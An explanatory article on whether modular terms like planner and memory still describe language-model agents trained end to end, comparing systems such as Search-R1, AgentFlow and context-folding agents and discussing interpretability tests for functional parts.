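# Whether modular cognitive descriptions still apply to end-to-end trained agents

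## Agents built from parts, agents trained whole, and how to test for a part

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model (a system that continues text) chooses actions, such as searching the web, running code or moving a robot, and reads the results before choosing again. Researchers usually describe such agents as modular, meaning that they are made of distinct parts with distinct jobs. In this description, one part plans, another remembers, another fetches documents, and a controller decides which runs next. This was correct for many agents of 2022 and 2023, because programmers had written the parts as separate pieces of code and separate prompts. Developers now also train single models to search, call tools and manage their own notes, rewarding them for finishing the whole task. The old terms are still used, but it is unclear whether "planner" or "memory" refers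 to anything in such a model that does separate work. Researchers can investigate this by reading and altering the model's internal activity.

### Cognitive architectures and CoALA

The vocabulary is older than language models. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) defines a cognitive architecture as the memories, data formats, processes and interfaces of an intelligent agent that stay the same whatever the task. Psychologists use ACT-R mainly to model human behaviour, while Soar's main purpose is building general AI agents. Both have a working memory for the current situation and goals, a procedural memory of if-then rules, and a long-term memory of facts and experiences. At each step the program compares its rules with the contents of working memory, then picks a rule and applies it. That changes working memory, which may trigger another rule, a retrieval or a movement.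 In models of human behaviour, each step takes about 50 milliseconds. Learning can add to what the memories contain but cannot change how they are connected.

Neither architecture has a planning module. According to Laird, complex thought comes from long sequences of these small steps, without extra machinery for planning or language. When Soar's rules fail to settle on an action, it plans by opening a subproblem and working on it with the same rules and memory. This tradition therefore treats working memory as a part and planning as something the parts do together.

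*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applied the design to language models in a framework called CoALA. A language model by itself keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the surrounding program has to store any information that later calls need. CoALA's working memory is a data structure that persists between calls and holds recent observations, goals and half-finished reasoning. For each call, code copies some of this into the prompt, then parses the model's answer and saves the results back to working memory. Working memory can therefore hold more than the context window, which is the amount of text a model can read at one time. Long-term memory is divided into episodic (what happened earlier), semantic (facts) and procedural (how to do things). Procedural memory is partly in the agent's code and partly in the model's weights, the numbers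 that training adjusts.

CoALA also divides actions into external and internal ones. External actions affect things outside the agent, such as a robot's surroundings, a website or a person in conversation. Internal actions work on the agent's own memories. Retrieval reads from long-term memory, reasoning uses the model to update working memory, and learning writes to long-term memory. The agent chooses what to do in a decision loop. It proposes candidate actions, evaluates them, selects one and executes it, then starts again with whatever it has just observed.

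A small task from SayCan, a 2022 kitchen robot system that Sumers and colleagues discuss, can illustrate the loop. A user who has just exercised asks for a drink and a snack.

1. The proposal stage is trivial here, because SayCan puts forward all 551 skills the robot has, among them "find the apple" and "go to the table".
2. For the evaluation, the language model scores how useful each skill would be for this request, and a separately trained function scores how well the skill fits the robot's actual situation. Suppose "find the apple" gets 0.6 for usefulness and 0.9 for fit, while "pick up the apple" gets 0.7 and 0.1, since no apple is in reach. If the program multiplies the scores, the results are 0.54 and 0.07. (The scores are invented.)
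3. Selection takes the higher number and the robot goes looking for the apple.
4. Once it has found one, the new observation enters working memory, and on the next round "pick up the apple" scores well.

A fuller agent could use the same loop to retrieve a memory of the user turning down an apple last week, reason that a banana would be safer, and store the outcome afterwards. SayCan has none of these internal actions. ReAct, another method from 2022, has the model write out some reasoning before each action, but it proposes a single action and skips evaluation and selection. CoALA is useful for comparing agents because one chart covers both systems, with different boxes empty in each. But being able to fill in a box is weak evidence that a separate part of the agent does that work. In ReAct, for example, the "planner" is a sentence or two that the same model writes just before it acts.

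Sumers and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they asked where an agent ends, for example whether Wikipedia is part of an agent's semantic memory or part of its environment. They decide by control, so an offline copy that only the agent can edit counts as memory and the public site does not. They treat a proposing prompt and an evaluating prompt as one agent if the two depend on each other, but say they may be better thought of as two agents if each is useful on its own. They add that practitioners can pick whichever framing suits them as long as they use it consistently. That advice is reasonable when anyone can read the agent's code, but it helps much less when the agent is a few billion weights.

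### Agents trained whole

Sumers and colleagues already wondered whether stronger models would need less surrounding code. Two years later Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, described a shift of that kind and put it into two short formulas. For a pipeline agent:

a = f_pipeline(π_θ)

For what they call a model-native agent:

π_agent ≡ π_θ

Here *a* is the action the agent finally takes, π is a policy (the mapping from what an agent has observed to what it does next), and θ is all the model's weights. So π_θ is the language model's own policy, and π_agent is the policy of the whole agent. The term f_pipeline covers whatever people have written around the model, including the workflow code and, in this definition, the prompts. This layer, which engineers often call a scaffold, controls what the model sees and what happens to its output. In the first formula, hand-written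 logic calls the model, perhaps many times, and turns the results into an action. The sign ≡ in the second formula means "is the same thing as", so the model's choice is the agent's choice, with nothing in between.

Sang and colleagues trace the shift through planning, tool use and memory. Planning used to come from an outside symbolic planner or from prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning, but OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 learned to reason at length through training. Earlier agents called tools in a scripted cycle of thought, action and observation, whereas OpenAI's o3 learned when to call which tool. Memory used to consist of automatic summaries and document databases. In some newer systems, the model learns to edit its context as one of its actions.

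The identity sign is stricter than the accompanying text, which describes abilities moving into the model "progressively". Even an agent trained from start to finish needs some code to send its search queries and insert the results, and that code may also limit the number of turns. For a real system, it makes more sense to ask which decisions the code still makes. The second formula also does not specify the internal structure of π_θ. A policy treated as a single object can still contain a planner, much as one executable file can contain many subroutines.

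*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) surveys much the same field but keeps the modular terms. It treats planning, memory and tool use as interdependent policies that training can optimise jointly, whereas Sang and colleagues call the trained policy monolithic. Both definitions serve to frame a survey, and neither is based on measurements inside a model.

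Both surveys give reinforcement learning the central role. The older way to teach a model a task is imitation: people collect examples of good behaviour, and training makes the model more likely to reproduce them. For something like a research report this gets very expensive, since somebody would have to write down every search and every dead end. Reinforcement learning from task outcomes needs only a way to score the result. The model attempts the task, a checker gives the attempt a reward (1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, say), and the training procedure shifts the weights to make the actions in successful attempts more probable. Sang and colleagues write the aim as

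θ* = arg max_θ E_{τ∼π_θ}[R(τ)]

where τ is one complete attempt, R(τ) is its reward, and E is the average over the attempts the model would make with weights θ. Training looks for the weights θ* that make this average as high as possible.

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, the model tries the same task several times. Each attempt's credit is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. In this basic form, every step of a successful attempt receives the same credit, even a search that contributed nothing. Some methods add smaller rewards for progress along the way, but Zhang and colleagues still consider the problem of working out which tool call in a long chain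 deserves the credit largely unsolved.

An outcome reward contains no term for having a planner or for keeping memory separate from control. Training changes the weights in whatever way raises the score, which doesn't settle whether the agent ends up with a separate planner. One might form because separation works well, or because earlier training on text had already produced something like one, but planning could also be spread across the whole network.

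### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token's position. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds something to it. For a sense of scale, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers at each position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, write one layer's work (leaving out a rescaling step) as

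new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

Each component adds its output to the stream, so the stream at any layer is the original token's vector plus the sum of the contributions so far. Experimenters can therefore remove or replace one contribution and let the rest of the computation continue.

Attention heads mainly move information between positions. Each head computes a weight for every position available to it and copies information in proportion to those weights. In models that write text one token at a time, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The other block, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. Its units are neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result.

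Single neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions in the vector space. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large models, but it has led to a widely used tool, the sparse autoencoder. This small extra network approximates an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary, though it can miss things. Researchers call these entries sparse features, and many of them correspond to a recognisable topic or concept more cleanly than neurons do.

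Training can produce a working part that nobody designed. In the sequence A B C A B, for example, the sensible continuation is C. Researchers found two heads that work this out together in a small transformer made only of attention layers. An early head records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of C is marked as following B. A later head, working at the second B, finds that position and copies C. Removing such heads makes the small model worse at picking up patterns from its context. This is an example of a circuit, which *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes as the path through a model's components that computes some behaviour. The model was not an agent and was not trained with reinforcement learning, and continuing a repeated sequence is a very small job compared with planning a research task, so the example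 shows only that training can produce such parts.

Labels can also be too easy to apply. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares the residual stream to an addressable memory, because heads write to it and read from it. The comparison is apt, but it holds for every transformer, including one that has never taken an action, so it cannot show that a particular agent has a working memory in CoALA's sense.

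### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations to predict some property, such as whether a sentence has a plural subject or whether an agent is about to call a tool. Training the probe doesn't change the model. If the probe predicts the property accurately on new examples, the activations contain information about it.

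Even that modest conclusion needs controls, which *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews. Probes extract a surprising amount of information from networks with random weights, so a raw accuracy of 88% means little without a baseline. A flexible probe may also memorise its training examples. One remedy is a control task, in which researchers retrain the probe on the same inputs with random labels and subtract the second accuracy from the first. If the probe scores nearly as well on the random labels, its original accuracy is due more to the probe than to the model.

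To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers intervene, which means that they deliberately change activations and watch the behaviour.

In **ablation**, the experimenter sets an attention head's output or a feature to zero or to its average value, or deletes the one residual-stream direction that a probe uses. If performance drops, the model relied on what was removed.

**Steering** means taking a direction associated with a concept and adding a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model runs. Researchers have found a direction that makes a chat model more or less likely to refuse requests. Barez and colleagues caution that such a direction need not be the only or main place where the model represents refusal.

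In **patching**, the experimenter records some of a model's activations on one input and inserts them into a run on another input. Suppose an agent is looking for a hotel in Paris, and the experimenter inserts activations from a run about Rome. If the agent now searches for hotels in Rome and otherwise behaves as before, the inserted activations carried the destination.

According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour it is meant to explain, and it is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

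### Four tests for a functional part

A functional part is something in a system that does a specific job, and changing it affects that job as we would expect from its label. We can apply this definition using four tests.

1. *Readout.* The information that the label mentions can be read from the candidate part, with proper controls. For a planner this might be the next few intended steps.
2. *Predicted change.* Altering the candidate changes behaviour as the label predicts.
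3. *Separability.* Researchers can alter the candidate without upsetting other functions.
4. *Reuse.* The candidate does its job across many tasks.

The predicted-change test requires more than a different output, since almost any large enough change to a network produces one, usually nonsense. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) gives a stricter standard, called intervention faithfulness. If an experimenter shifts the value that a model represents, the output should shift to what would be correct for the new value. For example, if the experimenter changes an agent's internal count of remaining steps from five to two, the agent should behave as it does with two steps left.

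Barez and colleagues offer formulas that fit two of the tests. Their necessity score is one minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before. In an invented example, an agent finishes 80% of its planning tasks, but only 20% after researchers remove its supposed planner, so the score is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. Their specificity score divides the effect on the target behaviour by the sum of the effects on all the behaviours tested, including the target. If the ablation in the same example lowers performance by 60 points on planning, 10 on arithmetic, 5 on grammar and 5 on recalling facts, specificity is 60/80 = 0.75. If the other losses were 50, 50 and 40 points, specificity would be 0.3, and "planner" would be a poor name for a component that the other behaviours also depend on. No agreed threshold divides a part from a non-part, and separability in particular is a matter of degree.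 Researchers should also remove random components of the same size for comparison, because removing almost any component can lower a network's performance.

The reuse test follows from the labels "planner", "memory" and "controller", which name components that serve many tasks. A circuit that plans moves in a single puzzle may be real and pass the other three tests, but it would be a puzzle-solving routine, not the planner of an agent framework.

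These tests are fairly easy to run on an agent made of separate programs, because researchers can delete the memory database and see what the agent forgets. In an agent trained whole, they first have to find a candidate part, often starting with a probe. This makes it tempting to stop once the readout test succeeds.

An invented agent shows how this goes wrong. It searches a library catalogue, and after every search it either stops or continues. Two numbers in its activations matter for the story. One is *c*, the count of searches so far, which enters the network because the catalogue numbers its result pages. The other is *f*, which is 1 if the latest page contains the answer and 0 if it does not. Training has produced this stopping rule:

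stop if 0 × c + 1 × f > 0.5

A researcher might wrongly conclude that the agent has a budget controller that tracks its effort and ends the search once it has done enough. A probe reads *c* perfectly, and *c* predicts quite well when the agent will stop, because most answers turn up around the fifth search. But changing *c* from 2 to 9 while leaving *f* alone has no effect on the agent's behavior, because the rule multiplies the count by zero. Changing *f* from 0 to 1 makes the agent stop at once, on the second search, with no answer found. The count therefore passes the readout test but fails the test of predicted change.

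Real networks do this too. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers, which are image models rather than agents, on an object-counting task. In the final layers, a probe can accurately read the total from the positions that correspond to objects, yet altering those positions does not affect the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes recover little from the object positions, but altering them changes the model's count, so a weak probe result does not prove that the information is absent either.

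*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) finds a similar gap in a true-or-false task. The sparse features that a probe read overlapped only partly with those that the model's answer depended on. Ablating the shared features flipped the model's answers substantially more often than ablating an equal number of features that only the probe used, which suggests that much of what a probe picks up is a by-product.

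Probes sometimes find information that the model uses. Belinkov describes one experiment in which researchers used a probe for singular and plural subjects to nudge a language model's activations, and the model got better at verb agreement on test sentences. But in another, researchers deleted properties such as parts of speech from a model's activations, and the properties that probes had read most easily were not always the ones whose removal hurt the model's performance.

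A null result from ablation also needs careful interpretation. If a model stores the same information in two places, or has a second route to the same answer, removing one may change nothing even though the model was using it. Patching in a conflicting value can help because the model then has to act on one value or the other, but a strong backup copy can still override the patched value.

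## Search agents trained as one policy or with a separate planner

Developers have built agents that answer questions with a search engine both as pipelines and as single trained models, so search is a good place to compare the two designs. Early AI search products such as Perplexity were pipelines. One step expanded the user's question into search queries, another retrieved pages, and then a language model wrote an answer from them. The pipeline ran once per question, so the system could not search again after a poor first query.

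According to Sang and colleagues, Google was the first to introduce an agent called Deep Research, which searched over many turns before writing a report. Early versions relied on a hand-built pipeline to manage the searches and the writing. OpenAI released its own product of the same name on 2 February 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) attributes the product's abilities to end-to-end reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks. The system card (a safety report) for OpenAI's *deep research* says this training taught the model to search, click, scroll, read files, run Python code and combine material from many websites. Some training tasks had a known answer. Others were open-ended and came with a grading rubric, and a second model marked the responses.

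The trained model still does not make every decision. Since February 2026, for example, users have been able to limit Deep Research to sites they trust and interrupt it while it works.

### How one model learns to search

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is an open system, so anyone can inspect its training loop. It starts from Qwen2.5 language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The prompt tells the model to reason whenever it receives new information, and to put any search query between one pair of markers and its final answer between another. It does not tell the model how to break up a question or when to stop searching.

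1. The model writes until it finishes a query or an answer.
2. If it has written a query, the program sends this to the search engine and pastes the results into the text.
3. The model continues from there, with the results in its context window, and may search again.
4. The attempt ends when the model answers or runs out of permitted actions. If the model writes neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts a line telling it to rethink.
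5. A checker compares the answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise.

A model asked where the director of a film was born might search for the film, read the director's name, search for the director and answer "Lyon". If that answer is correct, training makes it more probable, along with both queries and the reasoning around them, even though nobody has labelled either query as good.

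The full training objective is

max_θ E[r(x, y)] − β D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where x is the question, y is the whole transcript of the attempt, and r is the reward. The second term measures how far the trained model has drifted from a reference model, and β sets how heavily drift counts against it. Jin and colleagues tried this with GRPO and with PPO, an older method that trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt is going.

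The transcript also contains search results, which the model did not write. Training on them would push the model towards reproducing web passages, so Jin and colleagues mask them and compute the update only from the tokens that the model generated. *ReSearch* (2025) presents a similar agent, trained with GRPO and without examples of reasoning steps to imitate.

Across seven question-answering datasets, Jin and colleagues report average relative gains of 41% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 20% for the smaller one over baselines that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program fetches passages and adds them to the prompt. The margin depends a good deal on how the systems are compared. Mei, Yang and Chen (2025), in *AI-SearchPlanner*, ran the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 on the same seven datasets but had a language model judge the answers. Search-R1 got 51.9% right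 and a simple RAG pipeline 45.7%, a relative gain of about 14%. An exact-match reward also teaches a model to phrase answers in the form that exact-match scoring accepts, which may account for some of the difference.

### The case for training the whole model

In a pipeline, whoever writes the query-expansion step has to guess what will help the answer-writing step two stages later. Training on the outcome measures what helps, so nobody has to guess. Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin led OpenAI's Deep Research. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future of AI Agents* (2025), one of them argued that optimising directly for the desired outcome gives much better results than trying to "glue together models" that nobody has optimised for the task. Pierre-Carl Langlais argued similarly in a 2025 essay that real agents will be trained.

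The argument is weaker where outcomes are hard to score. Sang and colleagues point out that a good research report needs qualities such as insight, which rewards capture poorly. They also warn that rewarding outcomes on the open web may increase hallucination, because a model can be rewarded for a right answer it reached through a spurious connection.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had expected much less from this kind of training. His 2023 post *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* favoured agents assembled from steps that people can understand, partly because people could then check each step. In the comments, he guessed that end-to-end optimisation would make "at most marginal differences in efficacy", probably smaller than those from reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training that makes chatbots follow instructions. Oliver Habryka,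 who runs the forum where the post appeared, replied that there would be more end-to-end training and that it would make a big difference.

Habryka's prediction was closer for search agents. OpenAI built a major product this way, and Search-R1 beat several prompted systems that used the same underlying model. Christiano also predicted that models trained end to end would still reason in steps that at least look comprehensible, split tasks into recognisable pieces and use tools through human interfaces. Search-R1 does all three, but its setup allowed little else, since its prompt asks for written reasoning and its only tool takes ordinary text queries.

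### Training only the planner

Mei and colleagues object that a single model has to learn two jobs from one score, planning the searches and writing the answer. Suppose an agent's searches find the necessary page in 80% of attempts, and the agent then reads the page correctly 60% of the time. Ignoring lucky guesses, it succeeds in 48% of attempts and fails in 52%. In 32% of all attempts, it finds the page but misreads it, so about three fifths of the attempts penalised in training contain good searching.

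If a stronger model writes the answers and gets 90% of them right when the search is good, failures fall to 28%, and only 8 of those percentage points involve a good search. The same kind of reward then gives the planner a much less noisy training signal. A single model can still learn from the noisier signal, since good searches succeed more often than bad ones on average, but it will probably need more attempts. Two other systems from 2025, Agent-as-Tool and RLTR, separate the planner for similar reasons.

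AI-SearchPlanner trains a 7-billion-parameter model to choose the searches and decide when to stop. It then passes the whole search record to a frozen model with 32 billion parameters, which writes the answer. ("Frozen" means that training leaves its weights alone.) Most of the planner's reward comes from this formula:

R_outcome = ½ + Score(a) − ½ × max(Score(a_direct), Score(a_RAG))

Each answer scores 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The term *a* is the answer reached with the planner's help, a_direct is the answer model's unaided answer, and a_RAG is the answer from a simple RAG pipeline. When *a* is correct, the planner's reward is 1.5 if both baselines are wrong and 1 if either is right. When *a* is wrong, the reward is 0.5 if both baselines are also wrong and 0 if either is right. The answer model also rates how sensible the search record is, which can add up to 0.5 to the reward.

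The system averaged 59.7% on the seven datasets with the 32-billion-parameter answer model, but comparing this score with Search-R1's is unfair because Search-R1 uses a single, much smaller model. When Mei and colleagues switched to a frozen 7-billion-parameter answer model without retraining the planner, the system scored 55.4%, compared with 51.9% for Search-R1.

Nearly all of that gain comes from questions that need facts from several places. On the three general datasets, where one good search is often enough, the pair averages 63.6% and Search-R1 averages 63.5%. On the four multi-step datasets, the averages are 49.3% and 43.3%. A better planner should help on multi-step questions, so this pattern supports Mei and colleagues' explanation more than the overall average does. The comparison is still confounded, because the pair uses two 7-billion-parameter models where Search-R1 uses one,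 and the planner learned from the scores and ratings of a much larger model.

### AgentFlow and Flow-GRPO

AgentFlow, introduced in *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), keeps more of the old division of labour. It has four modules. On each turn, the planner sets a sub-goal, picks a tool and selects the relevant material from memory. An executor runs the tool, and a verifier checks whether the system has enough information to answer. If it doesn't, code adds the result to a shared memory and the planner starts another turn. Once there is enough information or the turns run out, a generator writes the answer. The shared memory resembles CoALA's working memory in that ordinary code maintains it between calls to the model.

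In the main experiments, all four modules start as the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, so at first they differ only in their prompts and the inputs the code passes to them. Li and colleagues then train only the planner, so its weights diverge from those of the other modules. Their training method, Flow-GRPO, adapts GRPO to this setting.

1. The whole system attempts the same question eight times, with real tools and the current planner.
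2. A language model compares each final answer with the correct one and gives the attempt a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The program turns rewards into credit as in ordinary GRPO. If six of the eight attempts succeed, each success gets about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73.
4. Every decision the planner made in an attempt receives that attempt's credit. Each decision becomes a separate training example, made up of what the planner saw on that turn (the question, the tools and the memory) and what it wrote.
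5. The update makes the planner's words more probable where the credit is positive and less probable where it is negative. A cap limits the incentive to change any probability by much in one update, and a penalty discourages drift from the original model.

The formula averages over the turns in an attempt, so each decision carries half of the attempt's weight in a two-turn success and a fifth in a five-turn success.

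Like basic GRPO, Flow-GRPO doesn't identify which decision deserved the credit, so a pointless search in a successful attempt still gets +0.58. AgentFlow also has no stronger model to write its answers, so a good plan can still fail at the last step. Its advantage over training a single policy must come from other differences, such as training only the planning decisions and giving the planner a compact memory instead of a growing transcript.

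To isolate the effect of training, Li and colleagues changed only the planner and kept the other modules fixed. The untrained planner averaged 38.5% across six benchmarks. Replacing it with GPT-4o, a far larger model, added 5.8 points. Training the small planner to imitate GPT-4o's decisions lowered the average by 19 points, while training it with Flow-GRPO raised the average by 17.2. Flow-GRPO also changed which tools the planner chose. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's share of tool calls fell from 66.2% to 10.9%, while the share for a Wikipedia search that the planner had not used before training rose to 59.8%.

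In these experiments, AgentFlow's planner qualifies reasonably well as a functional part. Li and colleagues could replace it without changing the other modules, the choice of tools changed as one would expect from a planner, and the same planner worked for search, mathematics and science. It qualifies largely because people designed the system with a separate, replaceable planner.

### What the comparisons can settle

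Li and colleagues also compared AgentFlow with single models that use tools. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. Each model in these systems has about 7 billion parameters. GAIA is a benchmark of multi-step assistant tasks.

| Tasks | Best single tool-using model | AgentFlow, untrained planner | AgentFlow, trained planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search (four benchmarks) | 39.0 | 47.2 | 57.3 |
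| GAIA, text tasks only | 19.1 | 17.2 | 33.1 |
| Mathematics (three benchmarks) | 37.0 | 31.7 | 51.5 |
| Science (two benchmarks) | 59.4 | 56.5 | 63.5 |

On search, AgentFlow was 8.2 points ahead of the best trained single policies before its planner was trained. Almost half of its final lead on search therefore comes from the surrounding system, including its tools, and cannot be evidence about how best to train a planner. On the other tasks, AgentFlow was behind until its planner was trained, and then moved ahead.

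The systems also differed in their tools and computation. AgentFlow's planner could use Google, Wikipedia, a web-page reader and a Python interpreter, whereas Jin and colleagues trained Search-R1 with one search engine. AgentFlow also calls a model several times on each turn. Extra computation matters because raising AgentFlow's turn limit from three to ten improved its results on all four benchmarks tested.

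Differences in test set-up can shift scores by as much as some of the gaps between the two designs. On the same four search datasets, the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 averages 33.3% in Li and colleagues' results and 43.3% in Mei and colleagues'. That ten-point difference is larger than untrained AgentFlow's lead over the best single policy. None of these comparisons gives both designs the same starting model, tools, training data and total computation, as a fair trial would.

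In *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026) keep AgentFlow's four modules but change how the planner is trained, criticising Flow-GRPO for giving every decision the same credit. Their method scores several attempts at a question, with small deductions for extra tool calls and turns, and keeps the best and the worst. It then matches similar moments in the two attempts and trains the planner to prefer what it did in the better one. They report higher accuracy than AgentFlow with Flow-GRPO on four benchmarks. A bad step in the better attempt can still be reinforced, because the result of the whole attempt decides which step counts as better. Both systems have a separate planner, so the comparison provides little evidence about agents trained as a single policy.

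Together, the experiments make it plausible that dividing the work helps training, at least for small models on multi-step questions. They don't show whether a single policy such as Search-R1 contains a planner. The policy might have developed a planner that learned less because its reward was noisy, or it might choose each query from the text so far without representing later steps. Either could produce the scores in these papers.

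Search-R1's written reasoning may include a plan, such as finding the director first and the birthplace second. A researcher could edit that plan and see whether the next query changes to match. If it did, the written plan would be guiding the search, but the model might still use the same parts of the network to write the plan, the query and the answer. AgentFlow's planner might also use the same parts of its network for different tasks, because it is a 7-billion-parameter network that chooses the sub-goal, the tool and the relevant memories together.

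## Agents trained to manage their own context

Like ReAct and most agents that followed it, Search-R1 never deletes anything from its context, so every search makes it longer. This works for a question that needs four searches, although some questions need a hundred. In *AgentFold*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the context of a web agent of this kind and found that it had grown to about 90,000 tokens by the hundredth turn.

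A long enough task overflows any context window. Even before that happens, models can fail to use facts that are still inside the window. Attention also compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the computation for attention.

Scaffolds used to manage an agent's context with fixed rules. The simplest keeps the most recent text, such as the last 8,000 tokens, and drops the rest. Another asks a model for a summary whenever the window is nearly full. A third moves old material into an outside database and retrieves entries that look relevant. All of these follow a schedule that ignores what the agent is doing at the time, and the details lost in repeated summaries add up. Ye and colleagues calculate that if each new summary of the whole history has a 1% chance of dropping a given detail, a detail from the first step survives 100 summaries with probability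 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and 500 summaries with probability 0.7%. The 1% is an assumption, but any constant risk of loss has a similar effect.

### Editing the context as an action

Zhang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory as Action*, handed these decisions to the model. In their system, each record in the context (an action and its result) has an identifier. Besides searching and browsing, the agent has a memory action, which consists of a list of records to delete and a note to write. Ordinary code carries out the edit:

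new context = old context − listed records + note

If the context holds records 1 to 4 and the agent deletes 1 and 3, its next decision depends on records 2 and 4 and the note. The note also gets an identifier, so the agent can delete it later.

Editing the context causes a problem for training. Normally an attempt is one growing text, and the training program can run the model over it once because each token's context is everything before it. After an edit, this is no longer true. The full transcript includes records that were missing from the context when the model wrote the later steps, while the final context lacks records that were present when it wrote the earlier ones. Hiding the deleted records from the later steps does not solve the problem. Those steps still have access to record 4, and the model computed its internal states for record 4 while record 3 was in the context, so those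 states contain traces of the deleted text.

The remedy is to cut the attempt at every edit. An attempt of 12 steps with edits at steps 5 and 9 becomes three training segments:

- steps 1 to 5, starting from the original question
- steps 6 to 9, starting from the context that the first edit left
- steps 10 to 12, starting from the context that the second edit left

The text only grows within a segment, so standard training software can process it. A successful attempt earns a reward of 1, and one that exceeds 20,000 tokens of context or 40 steps gets −0.1. The program compares five attempts at each task and, as in basic GRPO, gives every segment the credit of its whole attempt, so even a harmful deletion gets the same credit as the rest of the attempt.

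Zhang, Shu and colleagues trained their models to imitate examples of memory use before starting reinforcement learning, because in preliminary tests even OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 ignored the memory action, called it repeatedly, or lost track of the task after using it. To produce the examples, they gave DeepSeek-V3.1 increasingly insistent reminders to clean up its context. They kept the successful examples, removed the reminders, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on the result.

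The main test bundles two to eight separate questions into one task. The trained 14-billion-parameter model answered 59.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 53.1% for Qwen3-235B, which is about 16 times larger and kept its full history. The trained model's context averaged about 3,500 tokens, roughly half the larger model's. The abstract gives the saving as 51%, but in the results that figure is the reduction in total tokens processed. The larger model had no training on this task, so the comparison mixes the benefit of managing memory with the benefit of training on the task.

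A fairer baseline is a version of Search-R1 that Zhang, Shu and colleagues trained from the same model on the same data, but without the memory action. On single questions, the agent with memory editing scored 53.7% and the baseline scored 53.5%. Memory editing helped on bundles of eight questions, where the context would otherwise have become crowded. There the agent with memory editing scored 54.3% and the baseline scored 39.3%, although neither had trained on more than three questions at once.

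Learning *when* to edit seems to matter much less. A variant that had to edit every five turns averaged 58.2%, less than a point below the agent that chose when to edit, and it used fewer tokens. The agent that chose when to edit did 2.7 points better on eight-question tasks but slightly worse on two-question tasks. With 200 tasks at each level, differences this small could be due to chance.

### Working through one fold

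AgentFold and Context-Folding are two other designs from October 2025. In AgentFold, the context contains the question, summaries of earlier steps, and the latest step in full. On every turn, the model writes its next action and a folding directive, which consists of a range of steps and one summary to replace them.

In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, an agent has to find a food shop with branches in Mexico and California. The Mexican branch is 7.8 km on foot from a certain McDonald's in Mexico City. The agent has spent eleven steps, mostly looking for the coordinates of the McDonald's.

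| | Steps in the context |
|---|---|
| Before | 0; 1–2; 3; 4; 5; 6–8; 9; 10; 11; 12; 13; 14; 15; step 16 in full |
| Directive | Replace steps 6 to 16 with a summary reporting that searches and visits to several sites failed to find the coordinates |
| After | 0; 1–2; 3; 4; 5; 6–16; step 17 in full |

The fold reduces fourteen blocks to seven, and the agent starts looking for shops that operate in both countries. During the eleven folded steps, the agent had found a candidate shop, Bazaar del Mundo, and seen that its website listed only one branch in California and none in Mexico. The new summary omits both facts. The shop's name remains in the context only because the agent repeats it in step 17, when it searches for a Mexican branch.

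Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, have the agent decide beforehand. It opens a branch with instructions for a subtask, works there with the main context still in view, and closes the branch with a message. Code then removes everything in between. If *a* is an action and *o* an observation, and the agent opens a branch at a₂ and closes it at a₄, the fold looks like this:

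before: a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, a₃, o₃, a₄, o₄

after: a₁, o₁, a₂, o₄

Here o₄ contains the closing message. In the McDonald's case, the agent would have had to open a branch at step 6 to find the coordinates, before it knew the search would fail. AgentFold can wait until a line of inquiry ends, but it has to write a directive every turn.

The two systems also differ in training. Ye and colleagues trained AgentFold, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, only by fine-tuning it on examples. It scored 36.2% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, while the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 30.0%. The agents compared with AgentFold used different models and training, so its lead may not come from folding. Sun and colleagues trained their folding agent with reinforcement learning on Seed-OSS-36B, and trained a ReAct agent on the same model and data for comparison. On 150 BrowseComp-Plus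 questions, the folding agent scored 62.0% with a 32,000-token window, while the ReAct agent scored 54.0% with a window ten times as large. On a software-repair benchmark, the folding agent scored 58.0% and the ReAct agent scored 57.4%.

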